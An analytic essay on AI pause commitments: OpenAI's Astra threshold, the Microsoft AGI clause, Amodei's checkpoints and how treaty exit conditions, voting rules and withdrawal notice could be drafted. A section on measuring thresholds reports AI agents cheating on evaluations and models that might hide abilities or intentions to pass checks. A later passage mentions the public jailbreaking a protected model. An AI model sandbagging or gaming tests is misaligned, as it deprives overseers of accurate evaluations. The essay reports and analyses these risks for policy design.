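OpenAI's framework got its first serious test with Astra, a model the company suspected of being dangerously good at hacking. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI invoked its critical threshold in August 2026 and locked the model down, but that Altman still intended to release it soon. In a letter sent the same month, Sanders argued that it was time for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop, as they had promised. He held Anthropic to the 2023 wording of its commitment, which the company had dropped six months earlier.

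Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI delayed Astra's launch in September to strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short, since the model was out by 11 September. OpenAI did act because of the capability threshold, whereas Anthropic's promise to pause never led it to act. But OpenAI itself decided when the threshold applied, which safeguards were enough, and when they were in place.

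### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when a nonprofit controlled the company. Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's technology, but the licence and the other commercial terms excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The exclusion was meant to keep such a powerful technology under the nonprofit's control.

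The clause gave OpenAI more bargaining power as its models grew more valuable. Its board could have cut Microsoft off from the newest models by declaring AGI, after Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. According to press reports, the companies added a financial test in 2023. A system had to be capable of earning early investors about $100 billion in profit, and Microsoft had to agree that it was. The test gave the contract a specific number, but profit is a poor measure of a system's ability and an even worse measure of its danger.

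The companies revised the deal in October 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to restructure itself, and again in April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement on the profit test | An independent expert panel, once OpenAI declares it | No decision needed for the two terms below |
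| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Runs through 2032 and includes AGI | Runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The 2025 version also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. A panel is an improvement on a board with a stake in the answer, but it would still have had to apply a definition that experts disagree on, with billions of dollars depending on the result. The 2026 version avoided the problem by making the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress.

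OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause governed these terms, so nobody knows how a dispute would have gone. Replacing the clause with dates was sensible for dividing money, because both companies wanted predictable terms. But the change also removed the original safeguard, which was meant to keep AGI away from an investor. The revised terms give the investor a licence to AGI, subject to safety guardrails.

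### Amodei's checkpoints

Amodei's checkpoint would apply only to models that show a dangerous capability, and other development would continue. A model that reached the checkpoint would wait until its developer had certified evidence that it was aligned. Amodei wants the evaluators embedded in each lab to confirm that the lab has taken enough time to align and safeguard its models. He also wants them to examine the training process as well as the finished products.

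Making a commitment depend on a capability threshold comes close to how others understand pacing. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level gets built. Mowshowitz prefers the group's option of requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, although he expects it to be harder to implement than the others.

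How long a model would be delayed depends almost entirely on the standard of evidence. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects the work to take many years. A lenient certifier would hardly delay the most capable models, but if Lifland is right, an honest one would hold them back for many years, much as California's waste condition has held back reactors.

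A checkpoint also has to catch an unsafe model every time it is submitted. Suppose a developer submits the same unsafe model once a year, and each review has a 10 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the model passes within five years is about 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). The chance of a mistake would be higher with several developers submitting unsafe models.

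Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. The objection is right about Anthropic's voluntary arrangement, though Amodei also wants governments to require the same of every frontier company.

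A checkpoint shared with China would be harder still. According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, and the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would be testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, followed by a speed limit on self-improving AI. Even the testing agreement would require rivals to let outsiders examine their best systems, and Coe and Vaynman think the need for such access often prevents arms control.

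### Can anyone tell when a model has crossed?

Anthropic's new research threshold amounts to AI doubling the rate of progress. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 at 1.1 to 2.9 times. It measured something slightly different, from another baseline, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic crossed the threshold. But even a careful outside study with unusual access can produce a range too wide to tell whether a threshold has been crossed.

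The wording has also kept changing. Version 3.1 specified that doubling meant faster progress in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's latest list (2026), and is the fifth in less than five months. Some of the revisions are improvements, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can redefine it every few weeks.

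Tests can lag behind the models. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that METR could not measure how well models work on their own on tasks longer than about 13 hours. Anthropic's first policy tried to allow for this lag with a buffer, so that warning signs would appear while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows elevenfold a year, and at that rate the buffer would last about nine months. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence.

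A developer can also get a low score by not trying hard to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of doing this, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and nothing suggests that it left them out deliberately. But an outsider who saw only the score would have struggled to tell whether the omission was deliberate.

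Models may distort their own test results. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model that hides its abilities would cross a threshold unnoticed, and one that hides its intentions could pass a checkpoint. Cheating to get a higher score, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026, is less dangerous in this respect because it would trigger a limit too early.

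### Who judges, and what would they lose?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company wants to proceed largely because rivals' models are dangerous too. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a model was highly capable and the company had cut important information from the public report. In April, the trust gained the power to request a review. Ball quotes Amodei's admission that, in the company's safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

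Companies made their commitments when a pause would have been cheap, but honestly reporting whether a model has reached the threshold becomes more expensive as models approach it. Anthropic spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing, so a pause that left a third of its computing idle would waste about $1 billion a month, not counting lost sales. Karpf's longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

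A developer that ignored a threshold for automated research could use the forbidden model to build a better one, so the reward for defecting is greatest at the point where the commitment is supposed to take effect. Arms agreements have this problem too, but usually in a milder form. A battleship that exceeded the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty gave a navy a modest advantage.

### Would a date work better?

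A fixed date avoids nearly all of these problems. Everyone can tell whether 1 January 2032 has arrived without a laboratory test, and nobody gains by misreporting it. Rivals who don't trust each other's evaluations can still agree on whether the date has arrived, which is a large advantage for a treaty.

But a date doesn't depend on how dangerous AI models are. A six-month pause in 2023 would have ended long before the models that worry Amodei existed. A date can also keep a limit in force after researchers have solved the problem. A threshold at least depends on what models can do, and it is more practical within one country, where a regulator can demand access and punish false reports.

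Some commitments combine a capability threshold with a time limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when a model advances the frontier, which takes judgment to determine, and ends by the calendar. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research was to end at AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. That wording suits a contract but is awkward for a safety limit. A halt that ended at proof of safety or in 2030, whichever came first, would expire in 2030 even without the proof. A halt that lasted until the later of the two might never end, because the proof might never come.

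## How can an AI pause be written so that it ends when it should?

Careful drafting can lower both the risk of an endless pause and the risk of a renewed race, but choosing whether the pause ends or continues by default mostly lowers one risk by raising the other. In one of the few papers on how an AI agreement should end, Finke recommends limiting AI for five years while a new organization works out when the limits could safely be relaxed. Members could leave on four months' notice.

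### Four tests for an exit condition

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute cap and can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The paper then judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four tests:

- *Accuracy.* The condition should track whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to game it.
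- *Verifiability.* Everyone should be able to tell whether the parties have met it.
- *Preservation of sovereignty.* A government that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out.
- *Precedent.* A similar condition should have worked in an earlier agreement.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

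| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
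| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, but none of the treaties Finke surveys offers a model for ending a whole agreement based on preparedness. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

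The rating for an absence of AI-related incidents looks too generous. Finke concedes that a quiet period under a cap is weak evidence of what would happen without one, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause incidents. It can also be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database that Finke cites counted 370 incidents in 2025, so a strict version of this condition could make a pause last a very long time.

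### Five years to write the conditions

Finke's two-stage plan borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention's members promised to do research and left binding limits to a later agreement, the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

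A fishing agreement is a closer precedent. Nine countries and the European Union have agreed not to fish commercially in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for 16 years. A joint research programme is studying whether the area could support a sustainable fishery, and the parties could later replace the ban with a treaty that allows fishing, according to Dialogue Earth's *Landmark Arctic fisheries agreement enters into force*. The ban has been in force for five years, and ArcticToday's *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China and the US working* calls it a bright spot in a region where the invasion of Ukraine has damaged most other cooperation. But ice covered the area all year until recently, so the parties gave up little by agreeing not to fish there.

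Under Finke's plan, the new organization proposes conditions but the parties must accept them, so it can't impose conditions that are too lax or too strict. The conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Waiting would let the parties see how the limits affect safety research before deciding what to require. But if the limits lapse when the parties disagree, a government that wants to race can reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. The organization should also report well before the deadline. American and Russian negotiators didn't finish replacements for the Interim Agreement or START I before they expired. A draft due in year three would leave two years to argue about it.

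### How much notice should a departing state give?

Finke bases the four-month notice period for leaving on one scenario. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data center for them. Members must be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead. Finke cites a planned build time of 12 months for a gigawatt site and about four months for the fastest build so far, and uses the shorter. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author analysed.

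The four-month build appears to be Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI built inside a former factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and estimates that the site had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2 September. At that point, the site had about 139 megawatts of power for its computers. The largest AI data center in November 2026 had about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

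Bigger sites take longer to build. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land at xAI's next site in February 2025. The first chips came online about eight months later, and the site reached 946 megawatts after about fifteen and a half months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, a range that includes projected dates.

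The right notice period depends on the cap, because an outsider needs a bigger site to reach a higher cap. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and that a training run takes about a month.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s or equivalent needed | Comparable site | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | Part of an existing data center | Little or none |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | Colossus 1 in September 2024 | 4 months |
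| 10^27 | 1 million | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | 15 months |

A notice period of four months is about right for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, if the outsider builds as fast as xAI did. With a cap of 10^27, the notice period could be much longer. With MIRI's cap of 10^24, construction would give members almost no warning, so they would have to watch chip sales instead.

Members might also notice an outsider's plans before Finke's scenario begins. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Epoch AI also assumes that a new data center usually starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. A member that gave notice when satellites showed the roof would be free to act before the data center opened. This wouldn't work for a converted factory like Colossus 1, which already had a roof.

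A short notice period also has a drawback, because it gives the other members little warning when one leaves to race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes 12 months' notice. A treaty could use both periods, requiring four months' notice if inspectors confirm that an outsider has enough chips to reach the cap, and 12 months' notice otherwise. It could also let members raise the cap together in response to an outsider, so that nobody had to leave.

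Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could plausibly develop frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is a strange example, since Japan ended it simply by giving notice.

### One clause, three cases

Here is a simplified version of Finke's plan, for an agreement between the United States and China.

> (1) No party shall train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP. (2) A technical body shall propose conditions for raising this cap. The conditions take effect once both parties accept them. (3) If the parties have accepted no conditions after five years, the cap lapses unless both agree to extend it. (4) A party may withdraw on four months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

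Replacing the end of paragraph 3 with "the cap continues unless both agree to lift it" would change the default. This makes no difference if the two governments want the same thing at year five. In the three cases below, they disagree and have accepted no conditions.

| Situation at year five | Cap lapses by default | Cap continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is solved, but one party still benefits from the cap | Development resumes | The pause outlives its purpose unless a party withdraws |
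| Safety is unsolved, but one party thinks it can win a race | The race resumes at once | The cap holds unless that party withdraws |
| An outsider is catching up, and only one party wants to respond by building | Both parties are free to build immediately | That party must give notice and wait four months |

*Safety is solved.* Suppose China is behind and wants to keep the United States from pulling further ahead. If the cap lapses by default, China can't stop development from resuming. If the cap continues by default, China can block an agreed ending, and the United States can leave only by claiming that solving safety counts as an extraordinary event. The withdrawal clause lets each party decide that for itself, so the United States could leave, but doing so would hurt it diplomatically even though the pause had already achieved its purpose.

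If safety is still unsolved when the cap's term ends, a cap that lapses by default lets either government restart the race by doing nothing. The race could also restart by accident if both governments wanted an extension but couldn't agree on its length, which is how the ban on digital customs duties ended in 2026. If the cap continues by default, a government that wants to race has to announce its withdrawal and give its rival four months to prepare.

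*A rival outside the agreement is catching up.* A lapse frees both members to respond, but they then have to race each other as well as the outsider. A cap that continues gives them a reason to negotiate a joint response first, such as a higher cap or pressure on the outsider to join. If they can't agree, the outsider could gain ground during the four-month wait. If the outsider appears in year three, only the withdrawal clause can help, because the default doesn't apply until year five.

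The two governments may not know whether safety is solved. Suppose each judges this correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, and votes accordingly.

| Mistake | Cap lapses by default | Cap continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is solved, but the cap stays | 4% | 36% |
| Safety is unsolved, but the cap ends | 36% | 4% |

Suppose two governments each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging whether safety is solved. If the cap lapses by default, it stays only if both vote to extend it. When safety is solved, the chance that both mistakenly do so is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the cap continues by default, one mistaken government is enough to keep it, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Changing the default swaps the risk of keeping the cap too long with the risk of ending it too early, but it doesn't make the governments better at judging safety.

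The better default depends on how likely each situation is and how much harm each mistake does. If q is the chance that safety is solved by year five, continuing by default is better in this example when:

harm from ending too early / harm from ending too late > q / (1 − q)

If there is an 80 percent chance that safety will be solved by the time a pause is due to end, continuing the pause is the better choice only if ending too early would be more than four times as harmful as ending too late. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will easily accept that it is, but someone who expects the delay to last for decades, as Barnett fears, may not.

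Frequent votes make a late ending less harmful. If the cap continues by default and the governments vote every year, honest mistakes have about a 5 percent chance (0.36^3) of keeping an unnecessary cap through three votes, assuming the votes are independent. But if safety remains unsolved, the chance of ending the cap too early rises from 4 percent with one vote to about 12 percent with three. More votes also don't help when a government keeps voting for the cap because it benefits from it.

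### Unanimity or a majority?

A majority vote is as likely to keep a default that should change as to change one that should stay, while unanimity favours keeping the default. If five governments each independently judge correctly 80 percent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong about 6 percent of the time, whichever default applies. Under unanimity, one mistaken government can block a needed change, which happens about 67 percent of the time. All five would have to be wrong to change the default by mistake, which happens only about 0.03 percent of the time. Replacing unanimity with a majority vote therefore makes governments much less likely to keep the default wrongly, but more likely to change it wrongly.

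In an agreement between only the United States and China, a majority requires both countries. Adding members would make it possible to decide by majority without unanimity, but neither country is likely to let others outvote it on a question of national survival. MIRI's earlier *Article XIV*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, let a majority of the executive council approve changes to definitions and methods. MIRI's later draft is stricter. It gives the council a veto over such changes and requires consensus for amendments, to protect the limits from short-term pressure. These rules would make a justified relaxation just as hard to pass.

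The voting rule can also change over time. A ban on mining in Antarctica continues by default, and until 2048 the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs can change it only by unanimous agreement. They also can't remove it unless binding rules on mining are in force, according to notes on the *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013), a British law. A later review procedure makes it easier to propose lifting the ban, because a conference can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the states that had a vote when the ban was agreed. But each of those states still has a veto, since the change takes effect only if they all ratify it, according to the text in Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*.

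An AI treaty with enough members could require a unanimous vote to lift the cap in the first five years, a three-quarters vote in the next five, and a simple majority after that. This would make an early race less likely without giving any one government a permanent veto.

Unlike the sample clause, the Arctic fishing agreement treats silence differently from disagreement. After its 16-year term, the ban renews automatically every five years unless a party objects, according to Open Polar's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. Any party can therefore end the ban by objecting, but it won't lapse because a government was too busy or distracted to renew it. An AI pause with this rule would avoid the kind of deadlock over an extension's length that ended the digital duties ban. It would offer no more protection than an ordinary expiry date against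 a government that wanted to race.

### Who certifies that AI is safe?

In the example above, each government judged safety itself, but governments would need advice from people who understand the technology. Finke considers a council of experts that estimates the overall risk of catastrophe, for example the chance of human extinction over 25 years, with and without the cap. Governments might dislike handing the decision to such a council. A government might worry mostly about unemployment while the council worries mostly about rogue AI, or it might accept more risk than the experts would.

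A council with narrower questions would be easier to accept. Finke suggests three things it might look for in a capable model:

- a mathematical proof that the model meets stated safety requirements
- resistance to determined attempts to make it produce harmful output
- an account of its internal workings complete enough to explain what it does

The test of resistance is the closest to current practice, and Finke's example shows how much the result depends on the details of the test. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to answer ten harmful questions, and nobody got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The model would have counted as safe under a treaty that specified only the private test.

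Some conditions for relaxing a pause would also give one government an indirect veto. Finke suggests that every member might have to publish plans for dealing with the effects of advanced AI, such as job losses. This is easy to check, but each government controls whether it publishes, so one that wanted to prolong the pause could withhold its plans. The same problem would arise if relaxing the pause depended on a particular country joining a global AI project. A treaty can avoid this by letting the other members go ahead once a member has missed a deadline.

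Under a better arrangement, the parties would agree in advance on the tests and on how far the cap rises when a model passes them. The council would then report only whether a model had passed. Governments would keep control over the rules, but they couldn't do what the whaling commission did and demand new conditions each time somebody met the old ones. The drawback is that tests written in year three may miss a danger that nobody discovers until year six.

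### Steps and monitoring

Finke imagines raising the cap in steps. The default matters even more here, because the process can stall at every step. Suppose there are five steps, safety is solved, and each government again judges correctly 80 percent of the time. If each step needs both governments to agree, the chance that all five happen on schedule is about 11 percent (0.64^5). If each step happens unless both object, the chance is about 82 percent (0.96^5).

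A cap that rises by default would be dangerous if safety were unsolved, because one mistaken government could then let each step go ahead. So the default should probably change as the cap rises. Small increases could happen automatically unless the technical body reported a failed test, while any step toward superintelligence would need explicit consent. Mistakes on the early steps are easier to correct, provided the treaty lets the parties lower the cap again.

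Monitoring can continue after the limits expire. Under the 2015 Iran deal, inspectors were due to monitor uranium ore concentrate for ten years after the cap on enrichment expired. If inspectors kept counting chips after an AI cap ended, each government could see whether its rival was preparing a sudden leap, and would have less reason to race out of fear. Under the INF Treaty, inspections ended while the limits stayed in force, and the two sides later argued over a missile that inspectors could no longer look for.

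Long-lasting monitoring could keep the powers used to enforce a pause in place after the pause ends. A treaty could limit this by keeping only the least intrusive monitoring. For example, chip counts might continue for ten years, while interviews with researchers and limits on their work would end with the pause.

### Where the two aims conflict

| Choice | Risk of an endless pause | Risk of a renewed race |
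|---|---|---|
| Cap lapses by default | Lower | Higher |
| All parties must agree to lift the cap | Higher | Lower |
| Fewer votes needed to lift the cap as time passes | Lower | Somewhat higher in later years |
| Short notice for withdrawal | Lower | Higher between members, but they can answer an outsider sooner |
| A departing state gives up its AI chips | Higher | Lower |
| Small increases by default | Lower | Lower than with a sudden end, if safety tests can stop them |
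| Chip monitoring after the cap ends | Little effect | Lower |
| Conditions due two years before the deadline | Lower | Lower |

The conflict is sharpest over withdrawal. MIRI's draft would require a departing state to remove its large AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them. Other members could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. These terms strongly deter racing, but they also stop a state from leaving in order to resume development after safety is solved. The only useful way out is consensus of the executive council, so a single council member could keep the pause going indefinitely.

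MIRI's researchers also describe ways to make a breakout less rewarding. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or they could build important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if either country left the agreement. Plan A similarly proposes destroying chips added since the deal if it breaks down, which would return the parties to roughly where they started. These measures reduce the overhang that makes a race after a failed pause dangerous. They need not prolong a successful pause, as long as the treaty applies them only if the agreement breaks down and lets the parties keep their chips when they end the limits together.

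For an agreement between two great powers, the most promising combination is probably a cap that continues by default, small automatic increases based on agreed tests, and notice periods that depend on the reason for leaving. This accepts a somewhat higher risk of an endless pause to lower the risk of a race. People who think the danger from AI is modest would have good reason to prefer an agreement that expires by default.
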